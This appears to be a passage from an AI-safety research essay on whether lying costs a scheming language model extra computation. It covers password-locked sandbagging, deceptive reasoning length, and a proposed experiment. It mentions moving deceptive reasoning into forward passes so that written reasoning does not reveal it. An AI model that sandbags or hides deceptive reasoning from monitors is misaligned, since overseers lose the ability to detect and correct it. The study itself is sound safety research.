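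Reversing the truth may not be a large part of what a schemer does. An honest model also has to compute the truth, so only the reversal is extra. A schemer's strategy is to do well in training, so it would mostly give the answers its trainers want, without reversing anything. It would have to lie about its own goals when asked, and perhaps about any work it was sabotaging. The speed argument would therefore stay mostly intact if reversal took very little computation, and would be only slightly stronger if it took a lot.

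Research on deliberate underperformance bears more directly on how a model decides when to deceive. Tan and colleagues trained models to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The models represented their intention to underperform in early layers, before the answer settled. In one version of Llama-3-8B, this signal peaked at layer 15 and the answer settled near layer 22. The model could therefore check for the password and answer the question within its 32 layers. But checking for a password is far easier than telling whether an apparent chance to escape is real or a trap.

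Written reasoning changes the argument because it has no fixed length. A developer who rewarded short reasoning would penalize every extra step. Hubinger suggests that this could discourage deception on easy inputs, where the honest route is shortest, but not on hard ones, where the model must think for a long time anyway. If lying doubled the length of the reasoning, as the GPT-OSS figures imply if taken at face value, the extra length would affect training much more than an extra 0.1 percent of a forward pass. However, the model could avoid the penalty by moving the deceptive part of its reasoning into the forward passes, where it uses no tokens, and Hubinger doubts that the written text would reveal it.

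### Whether the overhead grows with difficulty

There is a good case that reversing the truth adds negligible computation for simple facts. The model has to find the truth whether it lies or not. The reversal uses a small share of the network's layers and attention heads, and on a true/false question it only requires negating the answer. Much of the extra text a model writes before lying may come from interpreting an odd instruction. If this is right, a model that is willing to lie should do it as well as a perfect liar, however complicated the statement. It should also spend a roughly fixed number of extra reasoning tokens on understanding the role and picking an answer, so their share of the total should shrink as questions get harder.

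Some evidence suggests that the overhead of lying grows with the number of steps a question takes. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both lied less reliably on "and" statements, though their honest accuracy hardly fell. Gemma-4-e4b wrote 22.7 percent more when lying on questions that required it to apply a rule, but showed no clear difference on questions about what most people think, which took fewer steps. GPT-OSS wrote about twice as much when lying on nearly every kind of question, so its extra tokens also increased roughly in proportion to the length of its honest reasoning.

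Longer lies also have to be kept consistent. Carlsmith points out that an innocent person asked about the night of a murder can simply remember it, whereas the murderer has to make up details that fit together. Checking every new claim against all the earlier ones would take a liar 45 comparisons for ten claims and 190 for twenty. An honest speaker mostly avoids this work because true claims cannot contradict each other. On this view, a tight limit on layers or tokens should make lies fail before honest answers do, and the gap should grow with the number of steps or claims. Yuan and colleagues may have seen an early sign of this when Gemma-3-4B, while reasoning, held deceptive positions for fewer consecutive sentences than honest ones.

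Most of the evidence covers one-word lies, which fit both cases, so deciding between them will require harder lies. A researcher could join two, four and eight simple facts with "and", keep only the statements that a model judges correctly when honest, and then tell it to lie about them. To account for any unwillingness to lie, the same model would also judge the statements honestly with the labels swapped. It would do both tasks once with no written reasoning and once with a limited amount. If the overhead is negligible, the share of failed lies should stay level from two facts to eight. If the overhead grows, the share should rise as facts are added, most steeply when the model has the least room for written reasoning.
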